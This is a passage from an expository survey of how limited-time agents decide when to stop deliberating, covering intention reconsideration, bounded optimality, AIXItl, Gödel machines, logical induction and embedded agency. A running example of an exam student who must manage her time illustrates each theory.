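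The rule also leaves out how long planning takes. According to the value of computation, an agent should need a better reason to reconsider when reconsidering takes longer. But the adaptive agent abandoned its plans sooner when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes appear and vanish during a longer planning period, which makes replanning earlier attractive. This effect is real, but a rule that also subtracted the planning time might have kept the agent from replanning so often.

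The researchers gave the adaptive agent another advantage by telling it how often holes appear and keeping that rate constant throughout each trial. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have to learn the rate. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani objects that existing principles for reconsidering intentions are either too specific to one task or too computationally demanding. The Tileworld rule is too specific because it works only where distance is a good measure of an option's value.

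### The student's order of questions

The exam student can use her chosen order of questions as a filter. While working on question 2, she does not consider question 5, even if she remembers something useful about it. But she needs a way to override the filter if a question turns out to be much harder than she expected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student in an exam earns one mark a minute and needs two minutes to reconsider the order in which she answers the questions. During the exam, six things happen that might be reasons to change the order. In one case, changing it would gain her nine marks, before subtracting the time spent reconsidering. In the other five, she would keep the same order.

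| Policy | Times she reconsiders | Net gain in marks |
|---|---|---|
| never reconsider | 0 | 0 |
| reconsider every time | 6 | −3 |
| reconsider if a question has overrun by five minutes | 2, including the useful one | 5 |
| reconsider only when it will change the order | 1 | 7 |

The last policy meets Wooldridge and Parsons's condition, but she could follow it only if she already knew which event mattered. She can follow the five-minute rule by looking at the clock. Without such a rule, if she had to choose between always and never reconsidering, she would do better never to reconsider, even though she would miss the nine marks.

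### Whether keeping a plan can be irrational

Committing to a plan seems somewhat irrational. If the student could gain nine marks by changing her order, and would see this if she thought about it, then her own beliefs and goals count against keeping her plan. Her earlier choice does not make the plan any better now.

Bratman and colleagues accept that an agent that ignores a better option has, in one sense, acted suboptimally, but they don't criticize the agent for this when thinking about the option would have lost more than it gained. The case is harder when thinking would have been worthwhile, as when Rosie ignores a better tube that it could easily have compared with its own, because the agent does lose something. But an override that caught every such case would also cause more fruitless deliberation, so Bratman and colleagues judge an override by how well it works across all the situations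 the agent is likely to meet.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman develops this into a two-level view. People often keep an intention out of habit, without deciding to keep it. Bratman first judges these habits by their consequences, then judges a particular failure to reconsider by whether it comes from a good habit. The student who never reconsiders can therefore be rational even when she misses nine marks, if her only other policy would lose more marks. Bounded optimality is similar in that it applies to whole programs.

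This resembles a view in ethics on which an act is right if it follows a rule that generally has good results. J. J. C. Smart objected that it is "rule-worship" to follow such a rule when breaking it would clearly be better. Bratman tries to avoid a similar objection by limiting his view to cases in which the agent keeps its intention without deliberating. If the student has already reconsidered and found that another order would earn her nine more marks, she can't defend her old order by saying that it is usually best not to reconsider. That habit was useful only because it would have saved the two minutes she has already spent.

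An agent that can judge policies still has to find a good one. A policy that works in a slow-changing Tileworld may work badly in a fast one, and the agent may not know which kind of world it is in. Parsons and colleagues suggest that the agent could deliberate about its policy too, but this would add another level of control and could lead to a "tower of meta-controllers". Like the regress of deciding how to decide, this could use up the time that the policy was meant to save. The student can avoid this by reviewing her five-minute rule between exams, when thinking about it doesn't lose her marks.

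## Theories of the best possible agent with limited time

Between exams, the student could review her whole way of taking them, not just her five-minute rule. She could reconsider how long she plans, when she looks at the clock and when she gives up on a question. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian likewise define the best agent by its whole program. An agent is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program its machine could run in the same environments.

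### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian find two older standards of rationality inadequate. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, so it would have to calculate instantly. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program could meet the second standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

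In their model, time passes in ticks. At each tick, the machine M carries out a limited number of the program's instructions and produces an action. If the program has not reached a decision, this may be a null action or a repeat of the previous one. The environment moves to its next state either way. A program *l* therefore produces a complete history in an environment E, and the designer's utility function U gives that history a score. A designer who is unsure about the environment gives each possible one a probability p(E), and the program's value is

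V(*l*) = Σ p(E) · U(history of *l* on M in E).

A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest V(*l*) among all the programs that M can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because this number is finite, at least one bounded-optimal program exists.

The formula has no separate term for thinking time, so thinking lowers a program's score only through what happens in the environment while the program thinks. In the invented sixty-minute exam, a program that first calculates how long to spend choosing questions therefore scores lower than one that simply spends the right amount of time choosing, even if the second program contains no justification for that amount.

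### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

Russell and Subramanian construct some provably bounded-optimal programs for a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has sorted or rejected the current one, the machine jams.

The designer has several procedures for reading postcodes. Each has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for following its recommendation. A program runs some of these procedures in a fixed order. When the deadline arrives, or the program has run them all, the machine follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

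If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality single procedure that finishes in time, because running anything else first would only use up time. If the reward instead falls by a fixed amount *c* every second, the best program is the single procedure for which quality minus *c* times running time is highest.

When a deadline is uncertain, getting a quick answer first can be worthwhile. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds, and the machine detects its arrival. Procedure A takes two seconds, B takes five and C takes seven. The middle column of the table uses Russell and Subramanian's qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 for the three procedures. In the last column, A's quality is raised to 0.3.

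| Program | Value | Value with a better A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| A, then C | 0.21 | 0.28 |

With the original numbers, running A and then B has the same value as running B alone. The machine has an answer ready if the letter arrives early, but B finishes two seconds later, which cancels the gain. With a slightly better A, the sequence is clearly the best program.

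Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks of different speeds. At the best setting, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. They prove that at least one optimal sequence runs the networks in increasing order of quality, so the designer only has to decide which ones to include. With 40 networks, that leaves about a trillion possible sequences, but a method that builds a table of partial sequences needs at most about 1.3 million comparisons.

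These constructions cover only tasks made up of separate episodes, such as mail sorting, where one letter does not affect the next and only one answer counts for each letter. The exam student's marks add up across questions, and time she spends on question 1 is not available for question 2. The definition of bounded optimality applies to her exam, but the methods for constructing the mail sorter's program do not. Russell and Subramanian also leave out deadlines that arrive without warning, such as the one a researcher faces when someone else might publish first.

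### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant *k* and in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine *k* times as fast does at least as well in the worst case as any program on the original machine. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because the program decides when to act.

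Computer scientists already ignore constant factors when they compare the running times of ordinary algorithms. Russell and Subramanian prove that the usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of their standard.

The weaker standard lets a designer write one program without knowing when the deadline will come. This universal program runs a good program for a one-second deadline, then one for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. If the best program for the actual task would have an answer after five seconds, the universal program has one at least as good by the end of its eight-second run. By then it has used at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, and a machine four times as fast would finish the same work in less than four seconds.

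For the three procedures above, the universal program does nothing for the one-second deadline, then runs A twice and then C. The values below assume A's original quality and the same uncertain deadline.

| Program | Original machine | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| universal program | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| best program for that machine | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The universal program is close to the best on the fast machine, but on the original machine the designer would do better to run B alone. Similarly, if all of a student's work in an exam were thinking, a program that needed four times as long might achieve in sixty minutes only what the best program achieves in fifteen. In the invented exam, that would be about 15 marks instead of 73.

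The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. It can stop when it receives a warning of the deadline. If the reward instead falls with each second, the designer has to specify what quality of answer is good enough.

### Who solves the design problem

The designer of a bounded-optimal agent chooses its program, so the agent does not have to find the program or prove that it is the best. The regress of deciding how to decide therefore moves to the designer. As with a compiled policy, the time the designer spends does not count against the agent's sixty minutes.

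Part of the design can be learned from experience. Russell and Subramanian show that if a learning method finds procedures within 0.01 of the best available ones and estimates their quality to within 0.005, then with high probability the resulting program is worth at most 0.02 less than the optimal one. The designer must already know the procedures' running times and the distribution of deadlines.

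The designer also has to choose the environments and their probabilities. If the environment is an exam and the designer knows the questions in advance, the best program may simply write out the answers. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, call an agent that fits one particular environment best "pre-established". Such an agent doesn't need to adapt, but it will generally do badly in other environments. If the designer doesn't know which exam the agent will face, programs are scored by their average over all the possible exams, so the best one may still do badly on the exam it actually gets.

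### Hutter's agent and the turn that waits for it

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent for a designer who knows almost nothing about the environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can calculate its choices exactly.

In each turn, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward from its environment. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) calls these turns "interaction steps" to avoid confusion with steps of computation. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter points out that finding the shortest tour of a set of cities looks trivial for an agent that knows all the distances, because it searches every tour within a single turn. Hutter calls this solution unacceptable in practice. Searching the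 exam student's 3,628,800 possible orders of ten questions would be just as trivial for such an agent.

Hutter therefore defines a time-limited version, AIXItl. It has a limit *t* on how many steps each candidate program may run per turn, a limit *l* on the program's length in bits, and a limit on the length of proofs. It works as follows:

1. Before the first turn, the agent goes through every possible proof of the permitted length and finds the programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. It keeps those that are short enough.
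2. In each turn, it runs every remaining program for up to *t* steps. A program that has not answered by then gets a rating of zero.
3. It takes the action recommended by the program that predicts the highest reward for itself.

By Hutter's measure, which compares the rewards that programs predict for themselves, his agent does at least as well as any program of at most *l* bits that takes at most *t* steps per turn. But the agent itself takes on the order of 2^*l* · *t* steps per turn. For 100-bit programs, it needs a machine about 10³⁰ times as fast, whereas Russell and Subramanian's universal program needed one four times as fast.

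Whether AIXItl can represent the exam student depends on what counts as a turn. If a turn is one line of her answer, the exam clock has to stop while she works out the next line, so she can never run out of time by thinking.

If each turn is one second of the exam, the candidate programs can face time pressure. Hutter lets them keep their work between turns, so a candidate can plan for ten minutes without writing, which leaves it ten fewer minutes to write. However, AIXItl has to run all the candidates within each second. A computer that performs a trillion steps a second could give every 30-bit program only about 930 steps, and 30 bits is less than four characters of ordinary text. The proof search would also have to finish before the exam began.

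Hutter lists other limitations. A program may give good answers but be unable to justify them with a high enough provable estimate. And since the agent can switch programs at every turn, one program may have to continue another's strategy, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game.

Zimmermann and colleagues object that in this framework the agent and the environment each pause while the other computes, so the agent cannot tell whether the environment took a second or a billion years to produce its latest observation. In their alternative, both are finite-state machines that advance together at every tick. While the agent carries out a long calculation, its last or preliminary output keeps affecting the environment. The exam student fits this model well, since her output while she plans is a blank page.

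The model can also give credit for reaching the same action sooner, which Hutter's framework cannot do. Zimmermann and colleagues look for the agent that minimizes the greatest shortfall across environments, compared with the best agent for each one. They prove that such an agent exists if there are finitely many agents to choose from, but they do not show how to construct it. In a preliminary simulation with 500 random environments, giving agents more internal states reduced the greatest shortfall, with diminishing returns.

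### Proving that it is time to stop searching

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary method for dealing with its environment and a routine that searches for proofs. The program can read a hardware clock. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function, which can take into account the resources used by every computation, including the proof search.

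Suppose the search has produced a candidate rewrite. The machine adopts it only after proving that, at some time *t*₁,

utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search.

If the machine keeps searching, it may find a better rewrite later, so the right-hand side already includes the value of waiting for one. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that the switch is optimal, given the machine's axioms and its initial way of searching. The proof also covers how the switch will affect later rewrites, so the machine needs no separate level of reasoning for each level of self-improvement.

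The proof concerns a particular moment, so the machine first checks whether it can set the switch before the clock reaches *t*₁, and does not use the proof if it can't. Reading its own state takes time too. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine begins to read part of its memory at time 7,770,000 and obtains a statement about time 7,775,555. A step-logic agent's reports on its own ignorance are one step old for a similar reason.

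Schmidhuber gives an example similar to the exam. It is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to find the best route, but it will go hungry unless it leaves now. Schmidhuber expects the benefit of leaving to be easy to prove in principle, since the agent can work out the details of the route later. Near the end of the exam, the student could likewise prove that she should write down the answer she has, because she would hand in a blank page if she kept searching.

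Earlier in the exam, such a proof may be much harder to find. At minute five, she may have to show that another two minutes of search would not produce a sufficiently better plan, which could require predicting what her search will find. Schmidhuber notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. In that case, the student would have to keep searching to learn that she should have stopped.

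The Gödel machine can represent the student's situation better than AIXItl can, because its clock runs while it thinks and its life can end at a fixed time. But it still needs an initial decision about how to divide that time. If the student's first program spends half its time on proof search and finds nothing useful, she earns 30 marks instead of the 60 she could have earned by working throughout at one mark a minute. Schmidhuber's method of searching for proofs is also efficient only up to a constant factor, which can be large. If a proof technique takes one second to run but the search initially gives it a probability of one in a million, the search may need on the order of a million seconds, or almost twelve days, to reach its proof.

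Schmidhuber has a good objection to dismissing constant factors. Suppose an agent earns a reward each time it presses a lever. AIXItl would go through its enormous set of proofs before pressing the lever once. A Gödel machine that used AIXItl as its starting method might quickly prove that it should stop this preparation and press the lever.

### Beliefs that improve without a timetable

A student who cannot finish a calculation may still have a good idea of the answer. Ordinary probability theory has difficulty representing this because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that a digit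 far into the decimal expansion of π is a 7, as long as no efficient method predicts the digit better.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of 60%. Each day, their algorithm combines an ever-larger collection of trading strategies and sets prices at which the combination can make almost no profit. Over time, no strategy that a computer can generate efficiently must be able to earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They derive many properties of good reasoning from this condition. For instance, the probabilities become consistent in the limit, and the reasoner learns many patterns long before it can prove the individual cases.

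These guarantees have no useful deadlines. Suppose the reasoner prices a provable statement at 60 cents for a thousand days. A trader who buys one share a day makes $400, a large but limited profit. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the reasoner meets the condition. If it had only sixty days, its prices could therefore be nonsense on every one of them and it would still count as a logical inductor.

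Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable rule can give, for every provable statement and every level below certainty (such as 99%), a day after which the statement's probability stays above that level. With such a rule, a computer could decide whether any given statement was provable, which no computer can do in general. It would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that the probability failed to exceed after the day the rule gave for it. The first search would succeed if the statement had a proof, and the second would succeed if it had none, because its probability would then settle below certainty.

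A "day" lasts as long as the algorithm takes to calculate that day's prices, so its length can vary. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the running time largely unspecified, and they state that their algorithm neither uses resources efficiently nor selects which questions to work on.

Logical induction could therefore represent the student's changing confidence in an answer, including her expectation that her beliefs will be more accurate later. It could not determine whether that improvement is worth five minutes, or whether she should spend them on another question. Garrabrant and colleagues list a separate goal that their algorithm does not meet, which is to reason efficiently about the claims that matter to a decision.

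### An agent computed by its world

The theories above give the agent its own computer, separate from the environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that if we ever program an intelligent agent, the program will be part of the world and computed by it (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013).

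They do this in two stages. First they place the agent's memory and program inside the environment, which can then change or destroy them, while an outside device still computes the agent's next move instantly. In the second stage, the environment does this computing too. The agent no longer needs a time allowance, because the environment determines how much computing happens between one moment and the next.

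Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and π*ₜ* its state at time *t*. The value of a history up to time *t* − 1 is

V(π₁ … π*ₜ*₋₁) = Σ ρ(π*ₜ* | π₁ … π*ₜ*₋₁) · [γ*ₜ* · u(π₁ … π*ₜ*) + V(π₁ … π*ₜ*)].

Here ρ gives the probability of each possible next state, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ*ₜ* is the weight given to time *t*. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value within a chosen length limit. The formula contains no separate choice of action because the environment itself runs the program.

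Orseau and Ring imagine an agent inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and its utility is how long the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside the square and destroy the heart. Each update advances both the agent's thinking and any approaching glider, so the world keeps changing while the agent thinks.

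This theory can represent the exam student most completely. Her brain, her paper, the examiner and the clock would be parts of one process, and her deliberation would take whatever time that process required. But applying the theory would require knowing ρ, which for a real student means an accurate probabilistic model of the world around her. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they don't know ρ, and that for narrower tasks the theory may be a step back from bounded optimality because it hides the interaction between agent and environment.

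The designer again has to solve the problem. In Orseau and Ring's account, only the programmers who write π₁ make a genuine choice, and even they are part of the environment. The program does not have to solve the equation or work out how its own calculations will affect the world.

An agent that does reason about its future selves can also go wrong. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in one logical model, a naive form of such reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever, because each version of the agent expects a later version to do it. McDermott's Dudley made a related mistake when he dropped his plan because he expected it to succeed. A known deadline limits this kind of postponement, since in the last minute the student has no later self who could still write the answer.

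### An agent with more than one timeline

Orseau and Ring number the agent's states in a single sequence. John Wentworth argues in *Against Time in Agent Models* that this structure is wrong for an agent whose parts work in parallel. His argument comes from distributed computing, where several processes may read and change the same information without a shared clock.

Wentworth's example concerns a database and a copy of its latest value. The same problem could arise in a robot with separate modules for moving and planning. Suppose the moving module changes the recorded location from "corridor" to "hall" and then selects a plan for the hall. Meanwhile, the planning module reads the location and then selects a plan for the place it read. Each module carries out its two steps in order, but the steps of the two modules can interleave in any way.

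The steps of the two modules can run in six possible orders, and one of them leaves the robot with the wrong plan. In that order, the planning module reads "corridor", the moving module records "hall" and selects the hall plan, and the planning module then replaces the hall plan with the corridor plan. The robot is now in the hall with a plan for the corridor. With ten steps in each module, there would be 184,756 possible orders.

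Wentworth gives a short proof that no single timeline can represent the fixed order of steps in such a system. Neither of the moving module's first two steps is guaranteed to come before or after the planning module's first step, so a timeline would have to place all three at the same time. But the moving module's second step must come after its first.

Wentworth therefore replaces the line with a partial order, in which some events come before others and some pairs have no fixed order. A designer can draw this as a network of computations, with arrows from each computation to those that depend on it. The agent is then a chosen part of the network, and no shared clock updates all of it at once.

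In an ordinary run of the robot, an observer with a good enough clock could usually list the four steps in one order. A model with a single clock correctly describes one possible run, but a designer can't rely on that order before the system runs, because a plan that works in one run may fail in another.

A commenter on Wentworth's post gives a case that is harder to fit on a timeline. Two stored numbers, X and Y, both start at zero. One process sets X to 1 and then reads Y, while the other sets Y to 1 and then reads X. In any single ordering of these steps, at least one process must read a 1. On some computers, both can read zero, because one process's change may not reach the other immediately.

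Step-logic depends heavily on a single clock. It assumes that the agent has one set of beliefs at each step and finishes every available inference before the next. If the agent's memory is spread over several processors, one may already have stored the belief that the agent has a brother when another searches only its own memory and returns the answer that the agent does not. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's rules for inferring what the agent did not know a moment ago then also need to specify which processors count and when their messages arrive.

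Bounded optimality is easier to repair. Russell and Subramanian put all moments on a single timeline, but a designer can treat the order in which the parts finish as another uncertain feature of the environment. The designer then scores each program over the possible orders, as the mail sorter's designer scores programs over possible arrival times. This adds cases to consider but does not change what makes a program the best.

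A partial order alone is not enough for the exam, because it specifies what comes first but not how long anything takes. The student still needs to know whether her plan fits into the remaining minutes. In Dudley's feasibility test, a planner whose clock might be up to two steps slow could allow for the error by requiring

Now + WET + 2 ≤ *d*.

If the exam student's watch may be ten seconds slow, she can finish ten seconds early. The error matters much more to an agent whose parts take a minute to exchange messages and whose deadline is two minutes away.
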